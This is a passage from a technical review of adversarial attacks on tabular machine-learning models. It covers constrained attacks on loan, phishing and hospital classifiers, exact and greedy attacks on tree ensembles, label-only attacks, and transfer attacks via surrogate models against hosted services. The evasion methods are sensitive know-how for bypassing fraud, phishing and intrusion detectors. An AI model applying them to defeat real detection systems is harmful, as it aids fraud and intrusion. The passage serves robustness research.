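| TabICL | 59.6 / 18.5 / 10.2 | 96.7 / 82.9 / 20.2 | 75.5 / 38.2 / 30.5 |

Most of the models are easy to fool even when the changed rows must satisfy the constraints. The foundation models are less robust than STG, the best of the older networks. On URL, as on CTU, the gradient attack alone can overstate robustness. TabICL's accuracy on URL was 82.9% under the gradient attack but 20.2% after the search, so a gradient-only test would have made it look like the most robust model for phishing.

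### Why the datasets differ

Of the rows that RLN classified correctly, CAPGD fooled it on 99.7% in LCLD, 88% in URL and only 20% in WIDS.

The number of features does not explain this, because RLN was most vulnerable on LCLD, which has only 28 features, while URL has 63 and WIDS has 186. The linear theory's prediction that more features make a model more vulnerable assumed an L∞ budget. With an L2 budget of ε, the best attack on a linear model moves the input along the weight vector w and shifts the score by ε‖w‖₂. If the features are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the score's standard deviation is ‖w‖₂, so the attack shifts the score by ε standard deviations regardless of the number of features.

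The number of rules fits RLN's results better, but it cannot account for them alone either. LCLD has 9 rules, URL 14 and WIDS 31, and more rules leave fewer valid rows and make the penalties harder to satisfy. But the same rules applied to every model, and CAPGD fooled TabNet on 90% of the WIDS rows that TabNet had classified correctly. On LCLD, which has the fewest rules, STG lost only ten percentage points.

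Greater overlap between classes in some datasets is another possible explanation, but it fits the loan data better than the phishing data. None of the models predicts loan outcomes well, so many applications probably lie close to the decision boundary, where a small change is enough to change the prediction. The models separate phishing addresses from legitimate ones very accurately, yet RLN was still easy to fool on them.

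The differences between models suggest that the columns each one relies on also matter. If RLN bases its WIDS predictions mainly on columns that are fixed or tied to others, the attacker can do little, while TabNet may rely on columns that are easier to change. Grosse's networks became easier to fool when they could use only features that the attacker controlled, which is consistent with this explanation. Djilani and colleagues did not test it, and their datasets differ in task and size as well as rules. Running the same attack on WIDS without the rules would show how much protection they provide.

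The effect of relaxing the attack's limits also varied by dataset. When Djilani and colleagues doubled the distance budget to 1.0, the foundation models' accuracy kept falling on WIDS but hardly changed on URL and LCLD. Increasing MOEVA's search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the models' accuracy on URL but made no meaningful difference on LCLD. Some of the apparent robustness on URL and WIDS would therefore disappear under a stronger attack.

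### Attacks that use only the decision

A rejected applicant usually learns only the lender's decision, not the model's gradient or probabilities. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, designed an attack for this situation. It ranks the features with SHAP, which estimates how much each one contributed to a prediction, and then proceeds in three stages.

The attack first makes larger and larger random changes, mostly to the important columns, until the label changes. It then repeatedly tests a point between the last row with the original label and the first row with a new one. Suppose the lender rejects an income of $4,000 and approves $8,000, and the true threshold is $7,600. The attack would test $6,000, $7,000 and $7,500, all of which the lender rejects, then $7,750, which it approves. After nine tests, the remaining interval is less than $8 wide. Finally, the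 attack moves individual columns back towards their original values as long as the label stays wrong.

A categorical feature, such as whether someone rents or owns their home, has no intermediate values, so the attack orders the categories by their SHAP values and moves to the nearest valid one.

Kazoom and colleagues report success rates consistently above 90% with few queries per row. But the attack's first stage widens the search until the label changes, so we should expect a high success rate. As with Szegedy's attack on digits, the size of the change is more informative about the model than the success rate. The stated query count also covers only the search and the final reduction, not the calculation of the SHAP values.

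The attack keeps each column within its valid range and type. The paper says that it also enforces "business rules", but the attack changes one column at a time, and the paper describes no step for recalculating columns that depend on others. If the attack changed the loan's term to 60 months, the payment would also have to change to $266.93. A success rate above 90% therefore does not show that the same share of rows would satisfy all the relations between columns.

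Silva and colleagues measured part of this loss. Four of the five attacks in their AURORA tool use only the model's labels or confidence scores. The constrained version of each attack perturbs the row first, then rounds whole-number columns and keeps only the largest entry for each categorical feature. In the loan example, this correction would turn (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) back into "rent". The correction nearly halved one attack's success on a tree ensemble.

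AURORA's adjusted scores are a less reliable guide to feasibility. The penalty for invalid categories applies only to rows beyond a certain distance from the original, so a closer invalid row can still count as a complete success.

Attacks that account for the rules from the start lose less effectiveness. Since CAPGD cannot attack XGBoost, CAA's results for that model come entirely from MOEVA, which uses only the model's output probabilities. Among the rows that XGBoost classified correctly, MOEVA found a valid adversarial example for 85% in LCLD, 83% in URL and 56% in WIDS.

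## How can a decision-tree ensemble be attacked when it has no gradient?

MOEVA, the evolutionary search that fooled XGBoost, ignores the structure of the trees. An attacker who has the trees can search more directly by reading every threshold from the model, because the ensemble's output changes only where a feature crosses a threshold.

Suppose a lender adds up the outputs of two trees and approves an application if the sum is positive. Tree A gives −1.0 if the applicant's annual income is below $40,000, and +0.6 otherwise. Tree B gives −0.8 if the applicant has more than two debts, and +0.5 otherwise. One applicant has an income of $38,000 and three debts.

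| Income | Debts | Tree A | Tree B | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 3 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.8 | reject |
| 40 | 3 | +0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 | reject |
| 38 | 2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | reject |
| 40 | 2 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.1 | approve |

Neither change is enough alone, but the two together reverse the decision.

FGSM cannot find them. If income rises from 38 to 38.1, or even to 39.9, the score stays at −1.8. The gradient is therefore zero, and since sign(0) is 0, FGSM returns the application unchanged. PGD's random start does not help, because it almost certainly lands at another point where the gradient is zero. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it does not exist because the score jumps.

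### Estimating a gradient that is zero

Some black-box attacks estimate the gradient by slightly changing each feature and measuring how much the loss changes. In the example, the estimate is zero for any increase in income of less than 2. A larger increase would reveal the jump, but the attacker would have to know how large to make it.

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) measured how misleading this can be. They attacked XGBoost with ZOO, which estimates gradients by making small changes to the input, and with Square Attack, which makes random changes within the budget and keeps those that raise the loss. They averaged the model's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

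On a phishing dataset, XGBoost's average accuracy was 98.0% under ZOO, almost the same as its 98.1% on clean rows, but 36.2% under Square Attack. On a network-traffic dataset, it was 88.6% under ZOO and 29.9% under Square Attack. A shortage of queries does not explain ZOO's failure. On the phishing data, ZOO used 980 queries per row at each budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack, and increasing its steps from 20 to 200 made no difference. Random forests looked somewhat less robust under ZOO, with average accuracies of 91.5% and 80.6% on the two datasets, which Rajhans and Khawarev attribute to the smoother boundary produced by averaging many trees.

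This resembles gradient masking in neural networks. The low figures under Square Attack should also be read with caution, because they come from single runs on 300 rows, and many of the altered rows cannot be feasible. The paper describes the phishing features as having two or three possible values. Moving such a feature from one valid value to the next means changing it by at least one standard deviation, which is over three times the largest budget. The attack therefore shows that XGBoost's function is fragile, but not that a phisher could exploit this fragility with a real page.

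### Why the general problem is hard

Thresholds divide the space of inputs into boxes, and every input in a box gets the same score. The two trees create only four boxes, so the attacker can check them all. An ensemble with 28 features and ten thresholds on each creates 11²⁸ boxes, or about 10²⁹.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that no fast attack is likely to work on every ensemble. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. An example of a clause is "x₀ is true, or x₁ is false, or x₂ is true".

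The proof turns each clause into a tree. A feature value above 0.5 means "true", and any other value means "false". The tree tests the clause's three variables one after another, so exactly one path makes the clause false. For the clause above, that path has x₀ false, x₁ true and x₂ false. If the puzzle has 13 clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has a value of −13, and every other leaf has a value of +1.

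The trees add up to +13 if an input satisfies all 13 clauses, and to at most −13 + 12 = −1 if it fails any of them. Finding an input with a positive score is therefore the same as solving the puzzle. Anyone can also check a proposed answer quickly by running the trees, so the problem is NP-complete. A fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems, for which decades of research have found none. An attacker who wants the nearest input with a different label has to solve this problem and also minimise the distance.

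The proof concerns the worst case, and some ensembles are much easier to attack. With a single tree, the attacker can measure the distance to each leaf's box and choose the nearest one with the label they want. If every tree makes only one test, as in the lender's model, each feature contributes to the score separately. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can then choose the best value for each feature without considering the others. The difficulty comes from paths that test several features, because the effect of changing one feature may depend on the value of another.

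### The exact attack

Kantchelian and colleagues computed the smallest successful change for many practical ensembles by rewriting the attack as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a minimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers handle such programs well, although they can take a very long time on hard ones.

The program has a threshold variable for each distinct test in the trees. In the example, p is 1 if income is below 40, and q is 1 if there are more than two debts. Each leaf also has a variable, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. The variables a₁ and a₂ stand for tree A's leaves, worth −1.0 and +0.6, and b₁ and b₂ for tree B's leaves, worth −0.8 and +0.5. To change as few features as possible, the attacker solves:

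minimise (1 − p) + (1 − q)

subject to

a₁ = p and a₁ + a₂ = 1,

b₁ = q and b₁ + b₂ = 1,

−1.0a₁ + 0.6a₂ − 0.8b₁ + 0.5b₂ > 0,

where p and q are 0 or 1.

The applicant starts with p = q = 1, so the first line counts the changed features. The next two lines keep the leaves consistent with the thresholds and make each tree use exactly one leaf. The last condition requires the applicant to be approved. Only p = q = 0 satisfies all these conditions, so the smallest change that leads to approval alters two features.

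A solver can avoid trying every combination by first letting p and q take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve. The best fractional answer is p = 0 and q = 0.85, with an objective value of 1.15. No whole-number answer can have a lower value, so at least two features must change. Setting p = q = 0 changes exactly two, so the solver can stop. In larger problems, it fixes one variable at 0 and then at 1, computes a fractional answer for each case, and discards any case that cannot improve on the best whole-number solution found so far.

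Larger ensembles need two more kinds of condition. If another tree tests whether income is below 60, the program needs a variable p₆₀ and the condition p ≤ p₆₀, because an income below 40 is also below 60. In trees with several levels, the conditions on the lower tests are inequalities, since an input may never reach them.

The same variables can also be used to calculate distance. Within a box, the best value for a feature is the one closest to the original, so only a few distances need to be considered for each feature. With thresholds at 40 and 60, an income of 38 has to rise by 2 to cross the first and by 22 to cross both, so the distance is 2(1 − p₄₀) + 20(1 − p₆₀). Adding these formulas for all the features gives the L1 distance, and using squared distances instead gives the squared L2 distance. For L∞, the program minimises one extra variable that must be at least as large as every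 feature's change.

The program can also enforce some of the rules that make a row feasible. For a one-hot category such as home ownership, one linear constraint ensures that exactly one entry is 1. The attacker can also give each feature its own cost, as in the spam and fraud models that weigh an attack's cost against its gain.

An exact answer also helps the defender, because if the smallest successful change is larger than the budget, no attack within that budget can succeed on that input. A failed ZOO or Square Attack doesn't prove this, since either can miss a change that would work.

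### The greedy attack

Because the exact attack can be slow, Kantchelian and colleagues also designed an approximate one meant to change few features. At each step, it makes the single-feature change that raises the score most, and it stops when the label flips. For the rejected applicant, raising income to 40 adds 1.6 to the score and removing a debt adds 1.3. The attack therefore raises income first, which brings the score to −0.2, and then removes a debt, which brings it to +1.1.

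Finding the best single change is the slow part. A simple program would try a value on each side of every threshold and run the whole ensemble each time. Symbolic prediction avoids this by sending one partly specified row down each tree. The row may differ from the original in at most one feature, but the algorithm leaves open which feature and what value. At each test, it follows every branch the row can reach without changing a second feature. At each leaf it reaches, it records the changed feature, the range of values that leads there, and the effect on the score.

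For tree A, the algorithm records that an income of at least 40 adds 1.6 to the output, and for tree B, that having at most two debts adds 1.3. It adds up the effects of the same change across all trees and picks the largest total, visiting each test at most once. By the paper's own formulas, this cuts the running time by a factor of roughly the number of trees, although the paper calls the saving exponential. This is a large gain for an ensemble of 1,000 trees, and it made the attack fast enough to produce over 11 million examples for training a hardened model.

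The greedy attack can miss changes that only work together. Suppose a single tree gave +1 if income was at least 40 and debts were at most two, and −1 otherwise. If an applicant failed both conditions, fixing only one would leave the score at −1, so the greedy attack would have no basis for choosing either change. The exact attack would find the pair.

### Trees against other models

Kantchelian and colleagues used these methods to compare seven models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST. They chose 100 test images that all seven classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image under the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

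| Model | Test error | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees) | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest (80 trees) | 0.20% | exact |
| Shallow maxout model | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.25% | best found |
| Support vector machine with RBF kernel | 0.25% | best found |

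The two tree ensembles were among the most accurate models, but fooling them took the smallest changes under all four norms. The RBF support vector machine, which classifies an image by its similarity to stored examples, appeared the hardest to fool.

The last column matters for this ranking because the neural network and the support vector machine could be attacked only with gradient and greedy methods. Those attacks may have missed smaller changes, so these two models may be less robust than they looked. But the trees also ranked below both linear models and the maxout model under the exact method, so the trees' low ranking does not depend on weak attacks against the other models.

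Kantchelian and colleagues point out that boosted trees are extremely nonlinear but easier to fool than neural networks, which counts against the view that adversarial examples require near-linearity. Like a linear model, though, boosted trees add up many small contributions. An attacker who pushes many pixels slightly across thresholds can gain a little from each of many trees, much as FGSM gains a little from each pixel. The benchmark doesn't test whether this is why the trees are so easy to fool.

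The distances appear only in charts, but a later paper, *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020), gives numbers for a boosted model with the same number and depth of trees. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the smallest successful change to an image of a 2 or a 6 averaged 0.065 under L∞. When the attack minimised L1 instead, the changes across all 784 pixels totalled 0.57 on average, little more than half the range of a single pixel.

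MNIST's pixels can vary independently, so the comparison says little about tables.

### Moving from leaf to leaf

The exact attack took 29 seconds for each image of a 2 or 6, and 52 minutes for each row of HIGGS, a table of particle-collision measurements. Zhang and colleagues designed a faster attack that starts from an input the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original input.

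Any input reaches one leaf in each tree. The list of these leaves, called the leaf tuple, identifies the box of input space that contains the input. At each step, the attack considers the boxes whose tuples differ from the current one in a single tree. It rejects any box in which the model gives the correct label and moves to the remaining box closest to the original input. It stops when none of the remaining boxes is closer to the original input than the current one.

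Suppose the attack on the lender's model starts from an approved application with an income of 55 and no debts. The point in the same box closest to (38, 3) is (40, 2), so the attack moves there. Switching tree A to its other leaf would lower the score to −0.5, and switching tree B would lower it to −0.2. Either switch would lead to rejection, so the attack stops. In this case, it has found the smallest successful change.

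The method works well partly because a leaf usually depends on several features, so switching one tree can change several features at once. An attack that changes one feature at a time gets stuck more easily, and on the ten-digit version of MNIST its L2 distances were about twice as large (0.229 against 0.108). The method also only needs to consider trees whose thresholds keep the current point away from the original, because switching any other tree cannot bring the point closer. On MNIST, this left an average of 368 neighbouring boxes to check per step.

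The next table compares this attack with the exact attack and HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's output labels, on boosted trees. Distances are L∞ averages with each feature scaled from 0 to 1, and times are per input.

| Data | Features | Exact distance | Leaf-tuple distance | HopSkipJump distance | Exact time | Leaf-tuple time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 8 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.078 | 0.08 s | 0.002 s |
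| Forest cover types | 54 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.074 | 10 min | 0.04 s |
| HIGGS | 28 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 52 min | 0.04 s |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s | 784 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.277 | 29 s | 0.22 s |
| MNIST, ten digits | 784 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.117 | 375 s | 0.24 s |

On the three tabular datasets, the leaf-tuple attack found changes within 14% of the smallest possible, and on HIGGS it was about 87,000 times faster than the exact attack. On images, its changes were up to twice the minimum. On random forests, its L2 distances matched the exact ones to two decimal places on six of nine datasets. HopSkipJump did much worse on the digits. It follows the decision boundary, which has many corners in a tree ensemble, and it gets stuck when getting around a corner would require moving away from the original input.

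HIGGS needed the smallest changes, although it has only 28 features. This seems to contradict the linear theory's prediction that models with few inputs are harder to fool, but the data may explain it. A random forest classified only 70.2% of HIGGS rows correctly, so many rows probably lie near the decision boundary. And if a few extreme values stretch a column's range, a change of 0.4% of that range may be a noticeable part of the column's ordinary spread. The attack also didn't require the changed rows to be feasible.

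### Attacking thousands of rows

Researchers who test or harden a model often need an adversarial example for every row in a dataset. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) noticed that these examples tend to change the same few features. They generated 10,000 examples each for an MNIST model and a web-spam model. In both cases, more than 90% of the features each changed in no more than 5% of the examples.

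Their method first runs a few hundred ordinary attacks and counts how often each feature changes. It then selects the 5% of features that change most often. If attacks restricted to these features fail too often, it adds more, up to 40% of all features. For each remaining row, it holds the other features at their original values, removes every branch those values cannot reach, and attacks the smaller trees that are left.

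Any adversarial example found this way also fools the full ensemble, because the row never enters the branches that were cut off. But if the attack on the pruned trees fails, an adversarial example may still exist. In the lender's model, holding debts at three would fix tree B's output at −0.8, so the best possible score would be −0.2 and the attack would wrongly report that the decision could not be reversed. Such errors occurred in 6.4% of cases on average. A second version avoids them by attacking the full ensemble whenever the quick attempt fails.

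For XGBoost models, the exact attack on 10,000 rows produced these times:

| Data | Full ensemble | Speed-up, pruned only | Speed-up, with full attack as backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover types | 7.7 min | 3.0× | 2.3× |
| HIGGS | 3.7 h | 2.8× | 1.6× |
| Particle detections (MiniBooNE) | 2.7 h | 5.1× | 3.6× |
| Web spam | 23.7 min | 5.6× | 4.3× |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 and 5–9 | 20.0 min | 6.3× | 5.5× |

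The largest speed-up in any experiment was about 36-fold, for an approximate attack on a random forest. Some of the gains for random forests disappeared when the full attack was used as a backup, because the quick attempt failed more often.

The exact attack took less than a twentieth of a second per forest-cover row in the experiments by Cascioli and colleagues, compared with ten minutes in those by Zhang and colleagues. The two papers used different ensembles, and Cascioli and colleagues had reduced the task from seven classes to two. They also found that the time for the full attack grew with the depth and number of trees, so whether exact attacks are fast enough depends on the ensemble.

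### Results on real tables

Researchers have used many gradient-free attacks on tabular data, and Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude from their review that researchers still do not understand what makes such an attack effective under realistic constraints. Results from 2025 and 2026 range from almost total success to almost total failure.

Kazoom and colleagues report the highest success rates. Their label-based attack made XGBoost, CatBoost (another boosted-tree program) and random forests predict a chosen wrong label on 95.8% to 100% of rows in five tables. Their main results do not give the sizes of the changes, and in two of the tables a change can easily alter the right answer, so some of the "wrong" labels may have been correct for the altered rows. One of these tables contains finished games of noughts and crosses, where changing a square can change who won. The other lists the weights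 on a pair of scales and their distances from the centre, and the label is the side that tips. Kazoom and colleagues note that small changes to these numbers can directly alter the outcome.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares an optimised attack with random noise of the same size. On traffic from internet-connected household devices, with an L∞ budget of 0.5 in standardised units, an attack through a surrogate model fooled XGBoost on 64.7% of rows, while random noise fooled it on 26.1%. The attack was far more effective, but noise alone achieved over a third of its success rate. The attack could change every feature, and the paper cautions that the altered rows may not correspond to any possible network traffic.

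Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, found tree ensembles very hard to fool when the attacker could change only features that a real intruder could control. The models detect malicious network connections, using data from a corrected version of the CIC-IDS2017 collection. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, such as the size and timing of the packets it sent, but not the victim's replies or several protocol settings.

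One of Zaro's attacks was designed for trees. For each feature, it takes the model's thresholds that fall within the budget, tries values just below and above them, and keeps the value that lowers the alarm score most. The budget limits the change in each feature's logarithm. An ε of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and an ε of 0.5 allows about a fivefold change. Random forest and XGBoost still detected 99.7% of the altered attacks at ε = 0.2, and 99.3% and 99.2% respectively at ε = 0.5.

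This search changes one feature at a time, so it could have missed combinations of changes, like those to income and debts in the lender's model. Zaro therefore ran an exact search based on the program from 2016, which confirmed that the trees were robust within this budget.

According to the same paper, the figures may not carry over to a working network, because the random split put connections from the same attack session in both the training and test data. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the lowest detection rate under attack fell slightly, to 98.5% for the random forest and 98.2% for XGBoost. These attacks did not include the tree-specific search.

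The fixed features may explain much of this robustness. If the trees rely on the victim's replies, an intruder who can change only outgoing packets has little influence on the score. The alarm threshold may also matter. Zaro set it so that only 1% of harmless connections would trigger an alarm. Accurate models probably give most harmless connections very low scores, so an attack would need a score nearly as low to escape detection.

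Feasibility rules do not always protect trees this well. MOEVA made XGBoost misclassify most of the loan applications it had originally classified correctly. But those applications were probably much closer to the decision boundary than the malicious connections were, since Zaro's detectors caught practically every unaltered attack.

A detector that resists small changes may still miss a new kind of attack. When Zaro left a whole family of attacks out of the training data, the random forest detected an average of 76.2% of that family, and XGBoost only 40.2%.

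## Do perturbations made for one kind of model fool another kind?

An attacker who cannot inspect a tree ensemble or send it many queries can craft adversarial examples against a surrogate neural network, and these may transfer to the ensemble. Neural networks may share adversarial examples because they learn similar weights from similar data. Decision trees have no such weights, so it is less clear why they would make the same mistakes.

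Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested transfer between five kinds of model trained on MNIST digits: a neural network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They used FGSM on the first two. For the support vector machine, they moved the image against the weights of the correct class. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each image the label of the most similar training image, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore applied FGSM to a smoothed version in which every training image votes and closer images count more.

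### An attack on a single tree

The decision tree needed an attack of its own, which takes four steps:

1. Find the leaf that the input reaches.
2. Go up one level and look in the other branch for a leaf with a different label.
3. If there is none, go up another level and look again.
4. Change the features tested on the way to the new leaf so that the input ends up there.

This attack succeeds on the single tree where the greedy attack failed. That tree required an income of at least $40,000 and at most two debts for approval. If the tree tests income first, an applicant with an income of $38,000 and three debts lands in a "reject" leaf. The other branch contains an "approve" leaf, so the attack raises income to $40,000 and removes one debt to reach that leaf.

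The attack does not look for the smallest change. Moving to a neighbouring leaf in the tree can require a much larger change to a feature than moving to a more distant leaf.

### The results on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues first tested transfer between models of the same kind. They trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images. Examples made for one logistic regression model fooled the other logistic regression models more than 94% of the time. For neural networks, the rate was at least 49%. The other three kinds of model were more resistant.

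They then trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 training images. Examples made for logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42% of the time. The tree was the easiest target overall, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29% depending on which model the examples were made for. The neural network was the hardest, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. These ranges include each model's errors on examples made for itself, so the highest figure may not be a transfer result. A majority vote of all five models was wrong on up to 44.14% of the examples.

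The comparison is not equally fair to all models because the perturbations differed in size. Those made for the tree had an average L1 size of 1.05%, presumably as a share of the largest possible change, while those made for the other models averaged 11.5%. The tree's 1.05% is equivalent to turning about eight of the 784 pixels from black to white, and the tree attack has no setting that would make its perturbations larger. If examples made for the tree rarely fool other models, it may simply be because their perturbations are about eleven times smaller.

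The error rates also include digits that a model would have misclassified without any attack. A single decision tree typically mislabels more than 10% of clean MNIST digits, compared with about 1% for a convolutional network like the one in this experiment. That difference is far too small to explain the tree's error rate of 87.42%.

Some of the tree's errors might be due to the size of the perturbation rather than its direction. FGSM with ε = 0.25 can turn a black background pixel noticeably grey. If the tree tests whether that pixel contains any ink, the change alters the result, even though the attacker chose its direction to fool a different model. Random changes of the same size might also fool the tree often, but Papernot and colleagues did not report a control with random noise.

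Later experiments with single trees gave mixed results. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) attacked VGG16, an image network, with FGSM and PGD, then gave the altered CIFAR-10 photographs to simpler classifiers, including a decision tree. These classifiers used counts of the edge directions in each part of the image instead of the pixels themselves. The attacks still cut their accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value, so converting pixels into these features did not prevent transfer.

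On data from wearable sensors, however, *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) found that decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers resisted adversarial examples from a neural network better than support vector machines and a linear classifier did. These attacks were targeted, so they succeeded only if the model gave a particular wrong label, whereas any wrong label counted in the MNIST experiment. Even if a tree is easy to fool, it may be hard to make it give the wrong label the attacker chose.

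### Training a surrogate by querying the target

In the attacks described so far, the attacker trains a surrogate model on labelled data of the same kind as the target's. Goodfellow points out that this leaves the attacker partly dependent on luck. An attacker who can query the target can instead train the surrogate to copy its answers, and the transfer rate improves as the copy becomes more accurate. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had already attacked a remotely hosted neural network this way, and the 2016 paper extended the method to other kinds of model.

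The attacker starts with a small set of images, in this case 100 digits, and asks the target to label them. The attacker trains a first surrogate on these labels and then repeats three steps:

1. For each image, compute how the surrogate's output for the target's label changes with each pixel.
2. Make a new image by moving every pixel by λ in the direction given by the sign of its slope. Papernot and colleagues used λ = 0.1.
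3. Ask the target to label the new images, add them to the training set and train a new surrogate.

Papernot and colleagues used the surrogate's gradient to choose query images that show how the target's answers change. Doubling the training set every round would take 102,400 queries over ten rounds, so they let it double for only three rounds. After that they added 400 randomly chosen new images per round, which reduced the total to 3,600 queries. They also reversed the sign of λ every three rounds, so that the new images alternately moved towards and away from the label the target had given.

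The table shows how often the surrogates gave test digits the same label as the target did. Each column is a target, and the refinements are the random selection and the changing sign.

| Surrogate | Neural network | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, basic method | 78.01% | 82.17% | 79.68% | 62.75% | 81.83% |
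| Neural network, both refinements | 82.90% | 83.33% | 77.22% | 48.62% | 82.46% |
| Logistic regression, basic method | 64.93% | 72.00% | 71.56% | 38.44% | 70.74% |
| Logistic regression, both refinements | 67.85% | 78.94% | 79.20% | 41.93% | 70.92% |

With both refinements, the neural surrogate matched 77% to 83% of the other models' labels but only 48.62% of the decision tree's. Support vector machine surrogates matched only about 12% of the labels from a neural network or logistic regression, little better than guessing.

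Papernot and colleagues suggest that the tree was hard to copy because it is not differentiable. But the nearest-neighbour classifier isn't differentiable either, and the neural surrogate copied it well. The tree may have been harder to copy partly because it makes more mistakes, which a surrogate has to reproduce.

The tree was the hardest model to copy but the easiest to fool. These results come from separate experiments, and Papernot and colleagues did not test whether examples made with a poor copy of the tree would fool the tree itself. Examples made with a logistic regression model fooled the tree 87.42% of the time, although that model was trained on 50,000 correctly labelled digits and not on the tree's predictions. An attacker with good data may therefore not need to copy a tree to fool it.

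An attacker who cannot query the target can also try to fool several surrogate models at once. Goodfellow cites a 2016 experiment on ImageNet in which a fifth network correctly classified only 0% to 6% of the examples made to fool four others.

### Amazon's and Google's services

Papernot and colleagues used their surrogates to attack models hosted by Amazon and Google. Both companies offered services that trained classifiers on customers' data. The researchers uploaded MNIST, and the resulting classifiers were about 92% accurate on clean test digits. They then acted as attackers who could see only the predicted labels. After training each surrogate, they altered 10,000 test digits with FGSM at ε = 0.3 and submitted them to the service. The table gives the share each service misclassified.

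| Surrogate | Queries | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Neural network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| Logistic regression, both refinements | 2,000 | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| Neural network, both refinements | 2,000 | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |

Papernot and colleagues then tried to protect the Google classifier by adding the adversarial digits to its training data and retraining it. A new neural surrogate produced examples that fooled the retrained classifier 94.2% of the time after 800 queries, and every time after 6,400.

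The experiment showed that an attacker can succeed without knowing what kind of model a service uses. It is weaker evidence about transfer between kinds of model, because Amazon's classifier was a logistic regression model, according to its documentation, and so was the most effective surrogate at 800 queries. Google had not disclosed what kind of model its service used.

These models also classified digits, whereas a company might use such a service to detect fraud or spam. The attacker could change every pixel by almost a third of its range and did not have to satisfy any other rules.

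### Transfer between models of real tables

Djilani and colleagues also tested transfer between their nine models of loan, phishing and hospital data. They tested the examples that the constrained adaptive attack (CAA) had made for each model on the other eight. The rules of a table do not depend on the model, so a feasible row remains feasible when the attacker submits it to another model.

The next table groups the models by type and shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost on average, leaving out examples made for the target itself.

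| Examples made for | Given to | LCLD (loans) | URL (phishing) | WIDS (hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | other neural networks | 33.0 | 28.8 | 7.8 |
| Neural networks | tree ensembles | 41.0 | 23.2 | 12.2 |
| Neural networks | foundation models | 34.2 | 34.6 | 10.5 |
| Tree ensembles | neural networks | 18.9 | 12.8 | 4.2 |
| Tree ensembles | the other tree ensemble | 25.6 | 25.8 | 11.9 |
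| Tree ensembles | foundation models | 27.4 | 29.1 | 12.8 |
| Foundation models | neural networks | 20.9 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Foundation models | tree ensembles | 32.5 | 25.9 | 22.2 |
| Foundation models | the other foundation model | 35.3 | 29.3 | 19.4 |

As on MNIST, examples transfer between very different kinds of model, and on all three datasets, those made for neural networks did more damage to trees than those made for trees did to neural networks. But trees were not the easiest target on phishing addresses, where examples made for neural networks did more damage to the foundation models and to other neural networks.

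Results varied widely between individual models, which the averages don't show. On the loan data, transferred attacks lowered the accuracy of STG, the most robust neural network, by at most seven percentage points. Few attacks made directly on STG succeeded, so it was also a poor source of examples to transfer to other models. On the hospital data, the examples that fooled the random forest had no effect on RLN, another neural network.

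As on MNIST, the attacks differed between sources, because CAA's gradient stage works on the neural networks but not on the trees. Its evolutionary search is designed to keep changes small, which may make the examples less likely to transfer. The difference in attacks is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Djilani and colleagues also used the gradient attack on the foundation models, and those examples did relatively little damage to the neural networks too.

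### When transfer beats a direct attack

The most useful transfer results are about how robust the trees really are. The table compares the trees' accuracy under the direct attack with their accuracy on the most damaging examples made for another model.

| Target | Data | No attack | Direct attack | Best transferred attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | LCLD | 64.6% | 27.5% | 6.5% | VIME |
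| XGBoost | LCLD | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.2% | VIME |
| Random forest | URL | 95.9% | 48.3% | 76.3% | RLN |
| XGBoost | URL | 97.4% | 16.3% | 46.6% | TabTransformer |
| Random forest | WIDS | 49.3% | 11.0% | 11.9% | TabNet |
| XGBoost | WIDS | 80.4% | 35.7% | 56.7% | TabICL |

On the loan data, the direct attack, an evolutionary search, reduced the random forest's accuracy to 27.5%, but examples made for VIME, a neural network, reduced it to 6.5%. The search had therefore missed many feasible rows that would have fooled the forest, and the 27.5% figure greatly overstated the forest's robustness. For XGBoost, examples made for VIME were as effective as the direct attack. The other tree ensemble was not the best source of transferred examples in any of the six cases.

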